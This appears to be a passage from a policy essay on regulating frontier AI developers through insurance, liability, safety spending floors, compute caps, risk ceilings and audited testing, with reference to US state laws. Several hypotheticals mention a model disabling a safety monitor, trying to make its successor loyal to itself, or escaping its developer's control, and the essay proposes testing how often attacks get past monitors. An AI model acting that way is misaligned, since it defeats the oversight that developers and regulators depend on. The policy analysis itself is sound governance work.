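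*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that insurers sometimes reduce their clients' legal liability instead of the harm those clients cause. For example, lawyers may keep an investigation's findings out of the record so that victims can't use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to limit AI coverage, because many businesses depend on the same few models and one fault could lead a large share of clients to file claims at once. They prefer rules that make developers report incidents and test their systems before anything goes wrong.

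Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and require precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says that insurers' worries made that precaution standard. Even crude premiums rise as a company grows, which discourages it from expanding a dangerous business too quickly. In the example, a developer that doubled its revenue might pay $24 million instead of $12 million.

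That might slow a small company, but $12 million is negligible for a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case against leaving AI safety to an ordinary insurance market, and Trout agrees that such a market would fail without government action. They disagree mainly about whether a specialised insurer would do better. Trout points out that Schwarcz has accepted elsewhere that such insurers can be good at reducing losses. A mutual could also borrow its members' engineers, who understand the models far better than an ordinary insurer would. It would still have to resist pressure from members to keep premiums low, so the mandate includes a rating requirement.

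### When the money is not enough, or no use

Some accidents would cost more than any company could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. Insurers as a group couldn't cover the remaining losses either. According to Trout, the total surplus behind US property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion, which must also cover every other disaster.

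A fund would still pay some of the claims and would give the owners more to lose. It could also make punitive damages, the remedy *Noema* proposes, more effective. If a model does $100 million of harm but could easily have done $1 trillion, a court could order the developer to pay $10 billion, so that it bears some of the larger risk before the larger accident happens. The threat of such an order deters a developer only if it has the money to pay.

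Money cannot remedy some harms. Anthropic states in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). A fund could help only before such harms occur, and only if the precautions that prevent insurable accidents also prevent the worst ones. Trout expects some overlap. A monitor that stops a model from breaking into a bank might also stop one from escaping its developer's control, but nobody knows how often it would.

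Trout has also suggested that the government charge developers a premium for disasters that no private insurer can cover. Nobody could collect after human extinction, so the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the revenue on safety. That matters because a requirement to hold funds doesn't produce safety research. Liability is also poor at encouraging such research, as a post from the Institute for Law & AI explains, because a developer pays the full cost of its research but much of the benefit goes to others.

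It is still unclear how to choose the sum without a record of past AI catastrophes. Trout's figures of $20 billion and $2 billion are based on what insurers can or might cover, not on how much harm a model could do.

Insurers have sometimes estimated risks well with little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The estimate in the latest government report at the time was once in 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be about right, and having money at stake may have made them more careful. But reactor designs changed slowly, while an estimate made for one AI model could be wrong for the next. Insurers also do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, as they did with the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001.

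Even when there is no record of past losses, a funding requirement can at least make someone estimate the risk and pay if the estimate is too low. A regulator could start with a sum that developers can raise or insure, require insurers to work through specific disaster scenarios, and revise the sum as evidence comes in. The regulator should say that the starting figure is a guess, or people may take it as proof that the developer can cover any loss.

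### Mehta's buffers

The safety buffers in Mehta's proposal consist of controls and extra testing, not money. Three metrics determine how large they must be.

The effective compute at risk score, described earlier, multiplies training compute by factors for autonomy and reach. Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, which a developer uses internally for research. Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer disclosed only part of what the model can do, the regulator uses the upper ends of the estimates, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts Model X in the highest risk tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, though fuller disclosure might have kept it below that threshold.

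Cumulative red-team hours count the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Each hour has a weight for the tester's independence and another for the access the tester had:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
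| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X needs 1,000 weighted hours and is 412 short. The developer could make up the difference with 412 hours of testing by the government institute, if it gave the institute full access, or with about 1,370 more hours by its own staff. The weights therefore reward independent testing without requiring it. The hours also don't measure what the testers found. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and would discount hours that repeat earlier tests.

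The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it becomes less reliable during long tasks.

| Metric | Absorbs a loss? | Measures a result? | Counts an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute at risk | No | No, it estimates how much harm the model could do | Partly, since it starts from training compute |
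| Red-team hours | No | No | Yes |
| Alignment robustness score | No | Yes, for the situations tested | No |

Because Model X misses both targets and is in the highest tier, its developer must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to other systems, freeze its number of users and pay for an independent evaluation. These restrictions could prevent an accident, which a fund can't do directly. But Mehta points out that a central bank can lend to the banking system in a crisis, while there is no similar rescue once a dangerous AI system has spread.

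A real capital rule could still use effective compute at risk, much as bank rules use risk-weighted assets. Suppose a regulator required $1 billion of funds for every 10²⁵ of the score. The developer of Model X would need $6.4 billion, or about $3.2 billion if it disclosed enough for the regulator to use the central estimate. Unlike a safety share, this requirement would rise when the developer gave a model more autonomy or connected it to more systems. The $1 billion would be hard to justify, because nobody has shown how much harm corresponds to each unit of the score, or that a model with twice the score could do twice the damage.

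## Choosing between the rules and combining them

A developer's model might shut down a hospital, and the same developer might later lose control of a stronger model. One rule won't suit both dangers, so a drafter should consider each kind of harm separately and ask five questions about it.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could money repair the harm? | Liability, with a requirement to hold funds or insurance | Rules that work before an accident, such as tests, limits on use and spending |
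| Can a test measure the danger beforehand? | A performance standard | A process standard, perhaps with a spending floor |
| Can an auditor tell safety work from ordinary work? | A spending floor | Compulsory publication, or a cap on research that makes models more capable |
| Are the developers much alike? | One percentage or limit for all of them | A requirement for each model or each developer |
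| Can the regulator see inside the company? | Tests of safeguards and estimates of risk | Rules that need only accounts and computing records |

Many harms call for more than one kind of rule. Money can repair most of what a hospital loses when its computers are down for a week, but not the death of a patient, so a drafter concerned about lethal accidents needs prevention as well as compensation. A drafter may also need to combine rules because only some risks can be measured. Outside testers can measure how often an attack gets past a monitor, but nobody can yet measure the chance that a developer will lose control of its models. A drafter can set a pass mark for the monitor and use a process standard for the risks that can't be measured.

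An auditor can usually tell whether chips are serving customers or doing research, but separating safety research from capability research is much harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capability research at, for example, 15 percent of computing power, instead of setting a minimum for safety. Any job that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Developers would still want to mislabel work, but doubtful cases would fall under the cap. However, a cap doesn't oblige anyone to do safety research, since a developer could use all the freed computing power to serve customers.

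When developers' budgets differ, the same percentage buys different amounts of safety, as it did with nursing care. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for a regulator to set a separate requirement for each, as the Federal Reserve does with stress capital buffers. Using a published formula to set the requirements would make it harder for the regulator to favour one developer.

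The choice of rule often depends on what the regulator can check. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, to run compulsory tests on models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so a shortage of testers would favour the developer. The rule could let the regulator extend the deadline, but a slow regulator would then delay safe models too.

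Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a simple rule about computing power requires two checks. Auditors must confirm that the developer is using its declared chips as reported and that it has no others. Suppose a developer has 1 million chips but declares 900,000, and uses 225,000 of them for safety. It appears to meet a 25 percent floor, but its true share is 22.5 percent. Lifland argues that nearly every serious proposal for slowing AI development depends on these checks. This includes proposals that mainly require safeguards, since a developer could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips. Audited reports of computing use are therefore a sensible first step even for a drafter who hasn't chosen a rule.

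### What happens after a breach

US bank regulators must act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, and the consequences become more severe as capital falls further. Congress created this system, called prompt corrective action, in 1991 after a wave of bank failures. It works alongside the capital buffers.

The example bank faces limits on its dividends after a loss of 5, and after a loss of 6 it has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. A loss of 7 leaves equity of 3 and a ratio of 5.7 percent. Below 6 percent, regulators must go further, for example by ordering the bank to sell new shares or merge, limiting the interest it pays on deposits, or replacing its managers. A loss of 8.5 leaves equity of 1.5, or 1.6 percent of total assets. At 2 percent or less, regulators normally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, where someone else takes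 control of it.

At that point, the bank still has assets of 91.5 against deposits of 90. Regulators can justify taking a company from its owners because the ratio shows that depositors are next in line for losses. But the system is only as reliable as the reported figures. In its last annual accounts before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank reported a ratio far above every trigger.

A missed safety share provides no such justification. If a rule requires 20 percent, two developers that each spend 17 have the same shortfall, even if one has models too weak to do serious damage and the other has models that can break into the control systems of power plants. A third developer might spend 25 percent and have just caught its newest model disabling a monitor. A regulator that closed companies in order of their shortfalls would not close it.

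A drafter could still increase the penalty each time a developer misses its required share. That would help enforce the rule, but the penalties would depend on the developer's compliance record, which may have little to do with how near an accident is. A series of penalties comparable to those in banking would have to depend on a measure of danger, such as the results of safeguard tests.

### A floor on computing power or a ceiling on risk

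In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its computing floors, 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, with a ceiling on risk. Under the ceiling, several outside organisations would have the same access to a developer as its employees have. Each would estimate the existential risk from the developer's operations over a coming period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every developer, and require the average to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

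The 1 percent comes from the same illustrative example as Gan's 75 percent starting risk. Three developers that each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months have a combined risk of about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

A monthly limit also does not cap the total risk. If slower development stretched the 18 months to 30, the same limit would allow a combined risk of about 60 percent. A drafter who chooses a ceiling should add a limit for the whole period, or lower the monthly figure as the period gets longer.

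The AI Futures Project still prefers a well-run ceiling in principle, partly because of timing. Most of the extra time from a constant limit on research computing comes while models are fairly weak, but extra time is worth more later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. Under a ceiling, a developer could move quickly while the assessed risk was low and would have to slow down as it rose.

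The other reason is that a ceiling rewards any precaution that lowers the assessed risk, not only slowing down. Suppose a developer catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Under the floors, the developer can keep using that model as long as it meets the required computing shares. Under the ceiling, the discovery might raise the developer's assessed risk from 0.8 to 1.4 percent a month, and the developer would have to withdraw the model or get back below 1 percent another way. The ceiling would also give the developer a reason to use safer but more expensive designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

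But the risk estimate depends on who makes it. Suppose three assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.3, 0.9 and 3.0 percent. The average is 1.4 percent, and the developer must slow down. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with one who estimates 0.6 percent, the average drops to 0.6 percent and the developer no longer has to slow down, though nothing about its models has changed. Nobody could prove that either assessor was biased. A spending floor leaves officials much less room to help or punish a particular company.

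A monthly ceiling also gives developers little reason to do research that will take several years to produce benefits. A safety floor at least funds such research, whether or not the research lowers this month's risk.

The floors would also be quicker to introduce. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already slow frontier development with little preparation, while a ceiling needs competent assessors and a way to estimate risk. It therefore suggests starting with simple rules and moving towards the ceiling. It would immediately pilot a safety floor of roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out what developers should have to publish.

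By November the group was warning that it was too early to rely on this kind of assessment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

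Westover also objects that danger can arise before deployment. Thieves could steal an unreleased model or the methods behind it, and a developer that waits until its models are nearly dangerous may not be able to stop in time. These objections are weaker against the August proposal, whose assessors would look at everything the developer does. The lack of a reliable way to estimate risk is a problem for both, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk reports suggest.

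For now, Westover would restrict research directly. One option is to ban developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another is to limit computing for that research to 10 percent of what developers spend on computing at the end of 2026, or to zero. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use that time to set up something more durable.

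The group's latest proposals put more weight on limiting capability research than on requiring safety research. That is reasonable if the main aim is to gain time, since a cap works even if nobody knows which safety research is useful. A drafter who wants safety research still needs a spending floor or public funding.

### What current laws and proposals require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires certain developers of large frontier models to publish a framework for managing risk, disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risk thresholds, and report some safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law is mainly a process standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that it lets developers design their own practices and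 government bodies check what developers say about them. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws.

SB 53 addresses how much care developers should take only in its introductory findings, which say that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). That is closer to a risk-weighted requirement than to a fixed share of a budget, though the findings don't give a formula.

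New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. All three laws require developers to adopt and publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report critical incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, and neither of the other states requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

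The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, protects its systems and manages the risks of using models internally. That summary doesn't include a minimum level of spending, and neither do the summaries of the California and New York laws. A clean audit in Illinois would therefore show that a developer has a plan and carries it out, whether the plan costs $50 million or $5 billion.

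Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them. Someone injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

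The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft bill released in June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. If a similar freeze passed, a state that wanted to require a safety share would presumably have to wait.

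According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal legislation would cover companies that develop models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The $1 billion threshold helps determine which companies the rules cover and doesn't require them to spend anything on safety.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each developer, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. None of these is a spending share. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

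Amodei's speed limit would start as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These estimates come from an uncertain model, but they show that a rule's effect depends heavily on which activity it restricts.

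The Institute for Progress, a think tank, comes closest to a spending rule. It suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as safety research, serving customers or building new applications. A developer could therefore respond without doing more safety work. The plan gives no percentage and leaves open whether the government should try to influence how developers divide their resources. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is less than 1 percent of what a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends.

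### One rule in three versions

Suppose a drafter sets that developer's floor at 20 percent, or $2 billion a year. The number is only for illustration.

Under a floor alone, the developer must spend the required share every quarter, which comes to $500 million if its spending is even, and publish the results. The rule covers the whole corporate group, so the developer can't shrink its budget by moving research to an affiliate. An auditor checks the accounts and computing records.

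If the developer spends $1.7 billion in a year, it falls $300 million short. A fine of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, would be far cheaper than complying. The draft therefore requires the developer to pay independent safety researchers one and a half times the shortfall, or $450 million. An anonymous channel for employees, like the one Illinois requires, would help the auditor, because engineers often know what a training run was really for.

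The developer could comply by spending $2 billion on published work that meets the legal definition of safety, even if that work made no model safer and the developer couldn't pay for an accident.

**A floor that rises when a developer fails safety tests.** This version keeps the 20 percent floor and adds a test every six months. Outside testers choose the attacks and try to get the developer's most capable model past its monitoring. The consequences depend on how often the attacks succeed.

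| Attacks that succeed | Required safety share | Limits on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20%, or $2 billion a year | None |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | 25%, or $2.5 billion | No new users |
| More than 5%, up to 20% | 30%, or $3 billion | No new users, and no use in research on stronger models |
| More than 20% | 30%, or $3 billion | Withdrawal until it passes |

If 3 percent of attacks succeed in June, the developer must spend $625 million in each of the next two quarters instead of $500 million. Its total for the year rises to $2.25 billion.

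The steps of 5 percentage points are arbitrary, because a test result doesn't show how much a repair will cost. Their main purpose is to make failure expensive. A developer that could fix its monitor with a week of engineering would have a strong reason to do so. If nobody knew how to fix it, the extra money might go into work that achieved little, and only the limits on the model would protect anyone in the meantime, so a drafter who could keep only one of the two consequences should keep the limits.

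The test must also be large enough. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and the developer passes if no more than three succeed. A monitor that really misses 2 percent of attacks would pass about 15 percent of the time. One that misses only 0.5 percent would fail about 7 percent of the time, and its developer would face an undeserved increase. With 3,000 attempts and a limit of 30, both mistakes would be very rare, provided the attacks were varied enough.

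Every developer should face the same outside test. If the share depended on problems that developers found themselves, those that searched hardest would pay the most. One of the Institute for Progress's criteria for new rules is that they shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. The pass marks should also become stricter as models improve, because each missed attack by a stronger model could do more damage.

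A drafter could use capability as the trigger instead. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggests a 25 percent safety floor once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The floor would rise with further progress. This trigger doesn't depend on how well a monitor performs in a test, but it may come too late. ptd gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169 and assumes, as a simplification, that every 5 points doubles the danger. On that assumption, the floor wouldn't apply until a model was almost 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. ptd calls the proposal "obviously, not enough" and hopes mainly to set a precedent.

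Compliance with this second version would prove that the developer had met its spending share and obeyed any limits that its latest test result triggered. If the developer was on the lowest step, compliance would also show that its safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks the testers tried. It would not show how the model behaves against attacks that nobody thought of, or when the model recognises a test.

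**A floor plus a financial-responsibility requirement.** The third version returns to a fixed 20 percent floor and requires the developer to hold $20 billion in cash and government bonds beyond its debts. If the fund falls below $20 billion, the developer may not pay dividends or buy back shares. Below $15 billion, the developer may not train a more capable model. Below $10 billion, the regulator can order it to stop offering its riskiest models until it restores the fund.

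After an accident with claims of $6 billion, the developer would pay its victims in full and have $14 billion left. It would then have to raise at least $1 billion before training a stronger model. These steps resemble prompt corrective action, because the amount left shows how large a further loss the developer could pay for, though not how likely that loss is. If claims were $200 billion instead, victims would receive a tenth of what they were owed.

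The fund costs the developer money even if no accident happens. If investors expect a return of 10 percent and government bonds pay 4 percent, tying up $20 billion costs the developer $1.2 billion a year, more than half the safety floor. A company that already keeps that much cash would pay little or nothing extra.

Drafters must also specify when victims can claim. Amodei wants new AI legislation to leave existing liability law intact, so that a developer that had failed to take reasonable care couldn't avoid liability by complying with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself. But under a reasonable-care standard, the $20 billion helps only victims who can show the developer was careless. Drafters who want the fund to pay after any catastrophe the developer causes have to impose strict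 liability for such catastrophes.

Compliance with the third version would prove that the developer had spent $2 billion on qualifying work and, if its accounts are accurate, could pay up to $20 billion in claims. It wouldn't show whether the safeguards work. The second version tests them but provides no compensation, so a drafter worried about both hospitals and loss of control should combine the two. The spending floor and the fund could start first, because auditors can check both from records. Until the testers are ready, the floor should stay low and the regulator should be able to limit a model's use based on other evidence, such as a serious incident.
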